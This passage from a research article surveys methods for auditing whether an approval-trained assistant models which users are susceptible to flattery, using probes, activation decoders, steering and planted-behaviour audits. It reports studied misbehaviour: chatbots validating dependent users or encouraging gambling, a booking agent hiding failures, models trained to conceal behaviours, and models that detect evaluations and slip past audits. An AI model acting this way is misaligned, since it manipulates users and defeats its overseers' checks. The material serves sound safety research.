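With enough test users, a rise like this would be good evidence that approval training had made the model represent susceptibility more clearly, beyond what the wording reveals. Both versions of the model must process the same conversations, because a raw score can also change with the data. In a simulation where Garg could calculate the true ceiling, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data as the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score did not mean that the model's representation had broken down.

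A model may have learned to target users even if its scores are the same before and after training. Laubrock added about 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI-written news to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers shifted toward the labels, while probe results on the texts barely changed. An assistant could similarly learn in pretraining which users flattery pleases, so that training on thumbs-up data only teaches it to act on that knowledge.

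## Extract the model's beliefs about the user and test them by intervention

Probes are usually trained on labels that record who the user is, but an assistant can act only on what it assumes about the user, which may be wrong. Suppose an assistant mistakes an independent man for a dependent one because he thanks it warmly after every reply, and therefore validates his business plan. If a probe outputs "dependent", an auditor who grades it against the man's true character would mark that as an error, even though the probe correctly identified the assumption behind the assistant's reply.

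Researchers call such assumptions the model's "beliefs", as shorthand for something inside the model that predicts how it will answer. The term doesn't imply that a model believes things as people do.

### Revealed beliefs

To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, add questions to the end of a conversation. "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" can show which gender the model assumes, since advice to wear a dress suggests a woman. The researchers sample several answers, and a second language model judges which value each one assumes, with "none of the above" as an option. The revealed belief is the average of these judgements:

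revealed belief in a = average over answers of P(judge picks a | answer)

If the judge is certain about each of ten answers, and labels the assumed user female in six, male in one and neither in three, the revealed belief is 60 percent female and 10 percent male.

A belief extracted from the model has to be compared with what the model assumes when it has no information about the user. Llama 3.1, the Meta model that Choi and colleagues studied, tends to assume that users are American, so an answer in dollars reveals little. When Choi and colleagues built their training data, they kept an example only if it raised the model's belief in the intended value above this default.

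The same method could reveal the assistant's beliefs about dependence. The auditor might end both café conversations with "Who should I talk to before I decide?" If the assistant tells one woman to come back tomorrow and the other to ring a friend, it has made different assumptions about them.

But the question itself can determine the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with a model from the same family and found that its default user was male. An auditor therefore needs several follow-up questions that don't themselves favour any answer. For gender, Choi and colleagues found two that worked with the smaller of their two models: requests for a Wikipedia-style biography box and for an obituary. They found none for the larger model, or for any other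 attribute in real conversations.

Choi and colleagues' two requirements for a user model then serve as tests of a method. The method passes the consistency test if the belief it reads from the activations matches the revealed belief, and the control test if changing the activations to alter that reading also changes the model's later answers to match.

### A decoder that answers in words

A linear probe needs a separate set of labels for every attribute. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed training a language model to answer, in ordinary words, any question about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues trained such a model to answer questions like "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

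Their training data cover 80 attributes. Each example pairs a standing instruction that reveals something about the user (she exercises a few times a month) with a question whose answer should depend on it (how many calories she should eat). The researchers kept only examples where the model's answers showed the intended belief. This left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version, about 20 and 26 percent of the candidates respectively.

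The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input begins with a row of placeholder question marks, followed by a question in words. The researchers replace the placeholders' activations with those recorded from the original model, and train the decoder to answer the question. They record activations only from the user's message, not from the standing instruction that names the attribute, so that the decoder can't copy the attribute from the instruction.

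They then tried the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. With the smaller Llama, the decoder identified the person's gender correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73 percent of the time, and did so better than a linear probe trained on people's true gender. This would be expected if it decodes the model's assumptions about users rather than their actual gender.

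The 73 percent covers only conversations in which the biography and the obituary revealed the same gender, so it probably overstates how well the decoder would do on all conversations. With the larger Llama, the decoder was right about people's gender 47 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for direct open questions and 6 percent for direct multiple-choice questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. The 47 percent is hard to interpret because there is no revealed belief to compare it with, so the errors could come from the decoder or from the model's mistaken beliefs.

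The decoder is a capable language model, and the activations contain much of what the user wrote, so it might infer from her words that she is a woman even if the first model never did. Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with probes and direct questions but not with a text floor.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) restricts the decoder to a short list of concepts, which an encoder produces by compressing the activations. After training on Choi and colleagues' questions, the decoder read user attributes accurately. Across the paper's tests, it outperformed both direct questions and the original kind of decoder. A short list should make it harder for the decoder to reconstruct the conversation and draw its own conclusions, and an auditor can inspect the list.

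### Good reading doesn't guarantee control

To test whether they could control the model's replies, Choi and colleagues searched for a small change to the activations that would make the decoder say "male" instead of "female". They took 20 steps, each in the direction that most increased the probability of "male", then put the altered activations back into the original model and looked at its replies.

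The result depended on which activations the decoder read. When it read only a middle layer, the search soon changed the decoder's answer, but the original model's behaviour changed much less. The search had apparently found a way to change the answer without changing the model's belief. When the decoder read every layer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, the changes found by the search usually altered the model's behaviour too.

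A third version read every layer's keys and values, the numbers a model uses to look up information from earlier in the text. It read beliefs about as well as the others but could not control them, so reading every layer was not enough by itself. Decoders trained on Pan and colleagues' more general questions read beliefs almost perfectly from users' descriptions of themselves, yet were worse at controlling them. An auditor therefore can't use a decoder's reading accuracy to predict whether it will pass the control test.

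In a further check, the researchers chose what to change without using the decoder. They traced which individual neurons contributed to the model's belief about a user's country and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then increased the activation of the France neurons while the model processed messages from other users, such as one who can't start her day without a bowl of kimchi stew. The model became more likely to put France in her biography box, and the decoder's answer shifted in the same direction.

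This is better evidence that the decoder reads the belief the model uses, because the researchers found the neurons without the decoder and never trained it on such edits. The single-layer decoder tracked the edits just as well, so it could detect a change in the belief even though searching through it had failed to produce one.

### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues built a method around both tests, called Belief Self-Distillation. It compresses what a model infers about a user into 128 numbers, then checks whether a copy of the model that has never seen the conversation forms the same beliefs when given those numbers.

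The researchers first ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or help persuading someone. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers rotate the options, vary the wording and average the results. For conversation c and attribute a, this gives a set of probabilities, b(c, a).

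Next, they take the model's activations at one layer, h(c), at the last token of the conversation. A matrix A, a table of learned weights, compresses them into the user vector:

v(c) = A h(c)

For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces 4,096 numbers to 128. The second copy of the model then receives only a question about the user. A second matrix, B, expands the user vector and adds it to that copy's activations, s:

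s′ = s + B v(c)

The copy now answers with its own probabilities, b̂(c, a). Training leaves both copies unchanged and adjusts only A and B, to minimise the average of:

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b × ln(b / b̂), summed over the possible answers

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the first copy assigns probability 0.8 to the user trusting AI and 0.2 to her being sceptical. If the second copy assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.19. If it assigns 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is only 0.007. The second copy gets all its information about this particular user through the 128 numbers.

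The researchers used about 58,000 conversations and prompts, roughly half of them ordinary chats. Probes recovered Llama's beliefs from the user vector with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 from the full activations and 0.32 from random vectors, so the compression lost little.

To change the model's belief about a user, they averaged the user vectors for each value, such as "sceptical" and "trusting", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They added this direction to the model's activations and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers about the user flipped. For comparison, they did the same with directions computed from the full activations and with random directions of the same size.

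| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector gives much more control, especially in Llama. Where the change enters the model also matters. With the same user vector, the learned B did better than a random matrix on 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

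The comparison with the full activations somewhat favors the method, though, because the researchers trained A and B to reproduce answers to multiple-choice questions about users, then measured success with the same kind of question. Part of the 78 percent may reflect only an ability to change answers to such questions. The researchers also show edits changing open-ended replies, such as the hero of a story or a film recommendation, but these are only illustrations. Beliefs about a user's intent also affect whether a model refuses a request, so at least some edits affect more than multiple-choice answers.

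The method also helps with the problem, described earlier, that probes trained on explicit cues do poorly on natural conversations. In Llama, those probes scored 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in natural conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on sentences that stated an attribute outright. The comparison changes both the training text and the labels, which were what the user stated for the first probes and what the model inferred for the second.

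### The assumption that users want validation

Most of these beliefs are about who the user is. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) study what a model assumes the user wants, which is closer to what an approval-seeking assistant would need to know.

Researchers asked several models to describe the three most likely "mental models" of the person behind a message. For requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase and appeared in 12 to 16 percent of outputs on average. For forum posts whose authors were at fault, GPT-4o used the phrase 28 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27 percent. In a sample of everyday chatbot use, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

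The researchers then had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user seeks validation or is in the right. They trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, which gave them a direction, v, for each assumption. During a reply, they added it to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's premise.

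Each assumption had seven probes, which varied by Llama model and by the model that supplied the scores. The table shows the number of probes for which ratings rose or fell significantly as α increased.

| Assumption strengthened | Emotional validation | Indirect advice | Acceptance of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| User seeks emotional support | Rose for 7 | Rose for 7 | No clear change |
| User seeks validation | Rose for 7 | Rose for 1, fell for 2 | Fell for 1 |
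| User is in the right | Rose for 2 | Fell for 1 | Rose for 3 |
| User seeks information | Fell for 7 | Rose for 2, fell for 1 | Fell for 6 |
| User seeks objectivity | No clear change | Rose for 6 | No clear change |

Strengthening "seeks validation" made replies more comforting (rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 between α and the rating). It did not make the models more willing to accept a flawed premise. In the café example, the woman might get more sympathy and still read about both weaknesses in her plan.

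These correlations measure how steadily the ratings moved, not how far. A rating that rose by a hundredth of a point at every step would have a correlation of 1. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall change in acceptance of the premise as small, and steering had weaker and noisier effects on factual questions.

The last row contradicts their hypothesis. They expected a model that assumes the user wants objectivity to be less sycophantic, but its advice became more indirect. One explanation they offer is that weakening this assumption makes a model more opinionated, and therefore more direct. So the name researchers give a direction may not reliably indicate how steering along it changes a model's behaviour. When they analysed the combined effect of the assumptions expected to reduce sycophancy, they left out objectivity, which made the result look tidier than it would have if they had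 followed their original prediction.

Steering along assumptions lowered a reward model's score for reply quality by at most about 10 percent, while steering along directions trained to detect sycophancy itself lowered it by more than 50 percent. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions help produce the sycophancy. That is plausible, but a direction could also lower quality less simply because it makes replies less warm without changing much else.

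Two other facts make it less certain that the directions represent the model's own assumptions. First, many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, so those probes used Llama's activations to predict another model's scores of the user. Second, when the researchers asked the steered models for their assumptions again, the stated assumption moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and for only 15 of 36 in the smaller one. The smaller model is bad at stating assumptions in the first place, which may explain some of the failures. Cheng and colleagues also warn that steering does not establish a unique internal assumption, and that the directions may capture related features of the language.

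Requiring the models to state their assumptions before replying could also make their replies more sycophantic, so an auditor should ask for the assumptions in a separate copy of the conversation.

In one of the simulations, simulated users began by saying that they wanted validation, then said halfway through that they wanted objectivity. At the end, the models still scored them 0.39 higher on validation-seeking, on the scale from 0 to 1, than users who had asked for objectivity all along. An assistant that acted on such an outdated assumption would keep reassuring the woman who is tired of reassurance after she had asked it to stop.

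Training on approval isn't needed to explain this assumption. Cheng and colleagues showed people 48 questions phrased to seek reassurance. People thought the asker wanted emotional support or reassurance in 94 percent of cases, but when they imagined asking an AI the same question, they expected such support in only 58 percent. The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72. The researchers conclude that models have learned the conventions of human conversation and apply them to people who want something else from a machine.

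The two groups answered slightly different questions, one about what another person wanted and the other about what they would expect themselves, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But the explanation gives the auditor another reason to compare the model before and after approval training, since an assumption the model had before that training can't have come from users' thumbs-ups.

### What an intervention proves

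If adding a direction to the model's activations changes its replies, that shows the direction can cause the change, but not that the model uses the direction when it replies without the intervention.

Removing a direction comes closer to testing normal use. If d is a direction of length 1, the calculation is:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This removes the activations' component along d and leaves the rest unchanged. If two matched users then get more similar replies, the original difference between their replies depended at least partly on d.

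Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used this approach on film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote matched pairs of conversations, one with cues to the user's race, gender or age and the other with neutral remarks in their place. Both ended with the same request for five films. They then subtracted one conversation's activations from the other's. For many kinds of cue, a larger difference in activations went with a larger change in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues suggesting a White user did not change the recommendations in any of the five models, and the correlation for those cues was weak.

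Removing the difference could suppress a cue's effect, which is evidence that the models had been using that difference. But the researchers could remove one cue's influence without disturbing another's only for some models and attributes.

An auditor could combine both kinds of intervention in the matched-user test described earlier. The invented results below give the share of replies that validate the user.

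| Change to the activations | Dependent history | Independent history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 38% | 6 points |
| Remove the dependence direction | 39% | 38% | 1 point |
| Remove a random direction | 44% | 38% | 6 points |
| Add the dependence direction | 49% | 43% | 6 points |

Here the dependence direction accounts for most of the difference. Suppose instead that adding it raised validation to 60 percent for everyone, but removing it left the 6-point difference intact. Then adding the direction would make the assistant validate people more, but the direction would not explain why dependent users normally get more validation. The model's belief that a user is dependent could still explain it, because the model might store the same information in several places and use another copy.

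Random directions are a necessary control because even a random push can change a model's answers. In Qwen, random pushes flipped 27 percent of answers about the user, so a 30 percent flip rate would be little evidence that an intervention had a specific effect. A single random direction may also be unusually weak, so Holmov and colleagues compared each intervention with the best of three random ones. A useless intervention would win this comparison a quarter of the time. The user vector won 15 to 18 of 20 comparisons in each model. Directions from the full activations won only eight in OLMo, which could be luck, although their average flip rate was higher than that of the random directions.

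Steering along a direction may also change beliefs other than the intended one. When Holmov and colleagues changed one belief in Llama, an average of 37 percent of its answers about the other 12 attributes changed as well. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a new belief about a user's education could justify a new guess about her income. But the directions for four attributes, including trust in AI and tolerance of its errors, were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. If steering towards "trusting" made an assistant more flattering, the auditor could not tell which of the four beliefs was responsible. She should measure the other beliefs after every edit and report them with the intended change.

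The effects of different cues also may not be additive. When Yan and colleagues combined two kinds of cue, such as race and age, the shift in recommendations was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. An auditor who tested dependence and loneliness one at a time could misjudge how the assistant treats someone who shows signs of both.

Strong steering can also create behaviour that the model would never show on its own. Holmov and colleagues tried changes as large as 1.9 times the typical size of Llama's activations at that layer. They discarded settings at which the model often failed to give a usable answer, but a model can answer fluently even when its activations are unlike any that an ordinary conversation would cause.

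The auditor can guard against this by measuring how far apart the dependent and independent histories are along the direction and steering by no more than that distance. She could also copy the value from one matched conversation into the other, since both values occur naturally. If the replies change only at several times the natural distance, the experiment doesn't show what the assistant does with real users.

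Even a clear result would show only that the assistant uses a belief about dependence. An assistant that reflexively validates anyone who sounds dependent would produce the same table, because removing the signal for dependence would also stop the validation.

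## Design a test aimed at susceptibility itself

To tell a reflex from a prediction, an auditor has to look for the prediction. No published study appears to have probed a model for predictions of how a particular user's approval would change with the framing of a reply. Existing tools infer users' traits, their personalities or what they seem to want. Jaipersaud and colleagues came closest when they used personality probes to predict who would refuse to donate to charity. Very low agreeableness scores or very high neuroticism scores flagged many of the refusals by the fifth turn, but the opposite scores did poorly at identifying people who agreed. Even if this method predicted perfectly who would refuse, it would not show which wording would have changed a person's mind.

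The five steps below combine published methods into a test of susceptibility itself. Nobody seems to have run this test. The numbers are invented or calculated unless they come from a named study.

### Step 1: Train a positive case and a control

The auditor first needs a model that she knows treats susceptible users differently, so she can check whether her test detects the difference. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. To make one, she takes a copy of the assistant saved before any training on approval and trains it on feedback from simulated users, 2 percent of whom are gameable.

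In therapy-talk, a simple reflex could earn the reward. To prevent this, she makes 4 percent of the simulated users dependent, and has validation raise approval by 35 points for half of them and lower it by 35 points for the other half. An assistant that validates every dependent user then gains nothing over one that is candid with them all. An assistant that validates only the half who respond well gains 0.02 × 35, or 0.7 points, on average across all users. The histories must contain some clue to which half each dependent user belongs to, such as how the user once took a friend's criticism.

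The control is a second copy of the assistant, trained for just as long on the same users and conversations. Its reward comes from a judge that rates the advice without seeing the user's history or reaction, so flattering a susceptible user doesn't increase its reward.

A model that targets the right users might still have learned only a list of cues, so the auditor trains a third copy to state, when asked, how likely each user is to approve of each framing. If a probe can't find this prediction in a model trained to make it, the probe is too weak to use on other models.

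A different kind of model from the assistant should play the users. Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct both as the assistant and, in most of their environments, as the source of the users' ratings. A model probed there might predict the ratings well simply because it would have given the same ones.

Training can also damage a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 released models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On average, these kept 86 percent of the original model's score for chat quality and 47 percent of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Retraining them with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, significantly improved both. Wang and colleagues also recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones:

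weights = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

In one model with a planted age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias just as strong and moved the model's medical accuracy and reasoning back towards the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to be useful. After blending, the auditor would use matched users to confirm that her positive case still targets susceptible users.

### Step 2: Label users by their reactions

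The auditor labels users by their reactions instead of their descriptions. For each of 100 requests, the auditor has the original model write a candid version and a validating version of the same content, then records how often each user approves of the candid versions and of the validating ones. The user's label is the difference between the two approval rates.

A hundred may sound excessive, but noisy labels limit how well any probe can score. Chance contributes a variance of up to 0.25/100 for each framing, or 0.005 for the difference. If users' true susceptibilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, their variance is 0.0625, and the best possible probe explains:

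0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.005) = 93 percent of the variation in the labels

With ten requests instead of 100, the limit would be 56 percent, and a probe that read susceptibility perfectly would look mediocre.

### Step 3: Probe every model, within a trait

The auditor trains the same kind of probe on the original model, the control and the positive cases, and compares each probe's score with the text floor. Any improvement from the original model to the control would come from the extra training on these conversations, and any further improvement in the positive cases would come from the gameable feedback.

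Each score should come from users who share a trait, because a probe that detects only the trait can score well across a mixed population. Suppose half of the users are dependent, and validation works on 80 percent of the dependent users and 20 percent of the others. A probe that detects only dependence would have an AUC of 0.80 across all users, but only 0.50 among dependent users.

She could also look for the prediction without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them. In the positive case, they might mention how the user will take bad news. But the training rewards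 accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so she would need to check any such mention against other evidence.

### Step 4: Swap the representation between matched users

Take two women who are equally dependent and ask the same question, but who react to validation in opposite ways. If h₁ and h₂ are the model's activations for them, and d is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the auditor can give the first woman the second one's value:

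h₁′ = h₁ + (h₂ · d − h₁ · d) d

Suppose the positive case normally validates the first woman in 70 percent of replies and the second in 30 percent. After the swap, it validates the first in 38 percent, which closes 32 of the 40 points between them, or 80 percent of the gap. Swapping along a random direction should close almost none of the gap. Swapping along a direction for dependence should also close little of it, because the women are equally dependent.

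If no swap works even in the positive case, the technique is at fault, because something inside that model must be causing the different replies. The auditor could then try Holmov and colleagues' compact user vector, despite its side effects on other beliefs.

Passing such a test once may not be enough. In the steering tests in *SteerCheck* (2026), the researchers fixed the positive controls before seeing the confirmation data and compared each result with three kinds of random direction. Three of the four model-behaviour combinations passed, but none of the three held up under a more conservative sensitivity check.

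### Step 5: Change the cues

In the earlier steps, users revealed how susceptible they are through the kinds of remark that appeared in the model's training data. In the last step, the auditor repeats the probing and the swap on users who reveal it in other ways. For example, one user says that her favourite teacher harshly criticised her essays, and another says that hers always found something to praise.

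The text floor should fall to about 0.5, because the telling words from training no longer appear. A probe that still scores well must be using something more general than those words. If its score also falls to 0.5, the model has probably learned particular cues rather than a general ability to predict reactions. The new cues must have a meaning the model could infer. For example, a model that has learned from feedback that users who like red reward validation has no basis for predicting what users who like green will reward.

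Even this step leaves some room for argument, because some traits are defined by a reaction to a framing. For those traits, saying that a user has the trait is almost the same as saying that she is susceptible to the framing. For example, "she dislikes criticism" describes a trait, but it also comes very close to predicting how she will rate a candid reply.

### What each outcome would justify

After the test has worked on the positive cases, the auditor can run it on the released assistant. She would have to retrain the probe on that assistant's activations, ideally with labels from real people who had agreed to receive varied framings.

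| Outcome | What the auditor finds | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | The probe reads dependence but can't rank dependent users by their reactions | The assistant tells users apart. If it also targets them, a reflex is the likelier explanation. |
| Response represented but unused | The probe beats the text floor within a trait, but swaps don't change the framing | The susceptibility claim holds for these users. She has no evidence for the use claim, and should test again after any further training on approval. |
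| Response represented and used | The framing follows the swap, including with new cues | Both claims hold for users like these. Whether the tailoring is harmful is a separate question. |
| Nothing found | The probe doesn't beat the text floor, and swaps do nothing | This is evidence of absence only to the extent that the same test caught the positive cases. |

The last row follows from a short calculation. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50 percent estimate that the assistant contains a susceptibility model, and her test has a 5 percent false positive rate. If the test detects 95 percent of assistants that have such a model, finding nothing lowers her estimate to 5 percent. If it detects only half of them, her estimate falls to 34 percent. If she has never tried the test on an assistant known to have such a model, she can't do the calculation because she doesn't know the detection rate.

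Catching one positive model is not enough to establish the test's catch rate. Even if the test caught ten out of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 74 percent, because a test with that rate would still catch all ten about 5 percent of the time.

### How often audits find planted behaviours

Recent experiments suggest that auditors shouldn't assume a high catch rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. They gave an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, various tools and ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, which generates many texts for the audited model to complete.

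The tools that read or change activations did less well. On the easier models trained from documents describing the behaviour, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On the models with the more robust training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received that training, and the average success rate on them across all tools was 22 percent. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the auditor's estimate only from 50 to 45 percent.

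These figures may be too pessimistic for the test described here. This auditor knows what she is looking for, whereas the investigator had to guess what was wrong, which Sheshadri and colleagues found harder than checking a given hypothesis. But they also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training, as a susceptibility model learned from millions of thumbs-ups would.

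One of their behaviours was a simple form of targeting, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that use activations helped. The investigator had more success making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated staff from different companies. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts in the versions with the weaker training against confessing. An auditor could use the same method to find cues for her matched users, although a model trained on feedback from a whole population may not reveal so readily which users it favours.

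An audit's success also depends on the behaviour it is looking for. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. Race biases were the easiest to find and age biases the hardest. All three of their tools that use activations helped with race, but steering the model towards honesty made audits of the age biases worse. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the better auditors did without access to its activations (a correlation of 0.79). Auditors would lose that help if an assistant's model of user susceptibility never appeared in its reasoning.

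*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared up to seven ways of training the same harmless quirks into a small model and found that the training method matters too. When Wang and colleagues later reanalysed 19 of those models, a tool that converts intermediate activations into likely words tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. An auditor whose only positive case had lost much of its general knowledge could therefore reject a probe that would have worked on an undamaged assistant. She should train several positive cases, using different methods and different shares of gameable users, and report the probe's catch rate for each kind.

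An assistant might also behave differently because it recognises the test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in its activations that it sometimes treated a conversation as an evaluation without saying so. If an assistant recognised simulated users and gave all of them the candid reply, the swap test would show no difference. The auditor should look for signs that the assistant recognised the test before she accepts a null result.

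### Why a good audit can make a poor monitor

A company might want to run the finished probe on every conversation and raise an alarm whenever a user seems susceptible. Suppose that the probe flags 95 percent of susceptible users and correctly passes 95 percent of the others. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on p, the share of users who are susceptible:

correct alarms = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

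| Susceptible users | Correct alarms per 100,000 users | False alarms per 100,000 users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

If 2 percent of users were susceptible, nearly three in four alarms would be false. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the probe would have to correctly clear 99.8 percent of users who aren't susceptible. A second, equally accurate check on everyone flagged would raise the share of correct alarms from 28 to 88 percent, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first check's. Running the same probe on the user's next message would probably repeat many of the first errors.

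Anthropic already uses activation-based monitors, though not for this purpose as far as is known. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, leaving less for an outside reader to check. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A susceptibility monitor would also have the base-rate problem.

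An audit of the model largely avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the users. She can test 500 susceptible people and 500 others, whatever their shares in the population, and she doesn't need to classify each one correctly. Suppose her probe has an AUC of 0.7 among users who share a trait, and the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it would catch about 18 percent of susceptible users. In a population where 2 percent are susceptible, about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct, which makes it useless for deciding how to treat a particular user. But with 500 people in each group, an AUC of 0.7 is about 11 standard errors above chance, so the probe would clearly show that the model's activations carry information about users' reactions. The auditor would still need the text floor and the swap to find out whether the model had added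 anything to the user's words and whether it acted on that information.

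## Limit what the assistant learns and what it does with it

If an audit finds that an assistant flatters susceptible users more than others, its developer can retrain it, edit its activations or show users what it is doing. Retraining addresses the cause, but two obvious fixes to the training data have had disappointing results.

### Clean the training data

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data to the training data. They took two public collections of paired replies, one from Anthropic and one called PKU SafeRLHF, and marked the better reply in each pair as good and the worse one as bad. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful even when this data made up as much as 75 percent of the total.

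The likely reason is that the two kinds of data hardly conflict. General safety examples are unlikely to include a patient who trusts the chatbot completely and rewards it for encouraging her gambling, so a model can learn to be careful in the conversations those examples cover and still indulge her. Safety examples written for the same patients would contradict the thumbs-ups, and the developer would have to decide which should count for more.

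The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a veto for any score above 2. In a fourth version, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every case.

In the booking environment, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge could see the booking error and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive, but it still missed much of the steering, perhaps because each sentence looked harmless. Even a good travel agent might ask whether someone really wants to visit New York in this weather.

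In therapy-talk, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline cases. Suppose users prefer more harmful replies, and the filter discards everything above a harm score of 2. Of the replies that remain, users will prefer those scoring just under 2, so training pushes the model towards them. Nothing in the remaining data teaches it to stop at 2. After several rounds, the filter may be discarding most of the model's replies without changing how it behaves. In most environments, the judge did veto a large share of conversations. Training against the vetoed replies teaches the model what to avoid. This had some advantage, but combining it with the finer harm score brought no further gain.

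A judge that reads one conversation at a time also can't detect when another user received more candid advice. To catch targeting, it would need to compare replies to matched users, which means generating at least twice as many replies.

### Change whose reactions count

A developer could instead hide the traits that make targeting possible. Deleting stored profiles isn't enough, because the therapy chatbot also learned to recognise gameable users from their messages.

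Users also can't be expected to hide their own traits. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans which personal attributes a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. When told which attribute to conceal, they rewrote the text successfully in only 28 percent of cases. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective. Vaguer or more ambiguous wording worked better, but a user who needs specific advice can't always be vague.

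Successfully hiding users' traits from a model also carries a risk, because a model that can't tell users apart may validate everyone more readily. How much more depends on the mix of users. Zhang and colleagues think developers should audit and report that mix as they would a reward function.

The report should give each group's share of reactions as well as its share of users. In the earlier example, dependent users were 5 percent of users but supplied 34 percent of reactions. A developer could correct this by giving every user the same total weight, however often they react. If everyone reacts at least once, dependent users would have 5 percent of the total weight, and nobody would have to label them as dependent.

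Reweighting is a remedy for threshold shifts but only a weak one for targeting. Without it, a cue only 1.4 times as common among dependent users as among other users would cross the 42 percent threshold above which validation raises expected approval in the invented table. With reweighting, the cue would have to be nearly 14 times as common. Vague signs of dependence would therefore stop triggering flattery, but clear ones would still trigger it, because validating someone who is almost certainly dependent still gains about 35 points of approval.

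Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding simulated users who reward being challenged. They haven't tested this, and too many such users might produce an assistant that finds fault with people who did nothing wrong. They tested a penalty for endorsing users who privately wanted reflection or analysis. Endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In a third, it fell in conversations like those in training but rose by 9.5 points on test posts that asked for honesty. A second penalty, which took account of fault, removed endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in the third. They don't recommend either penalty as a fix.

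### Ask later, or ask someone else

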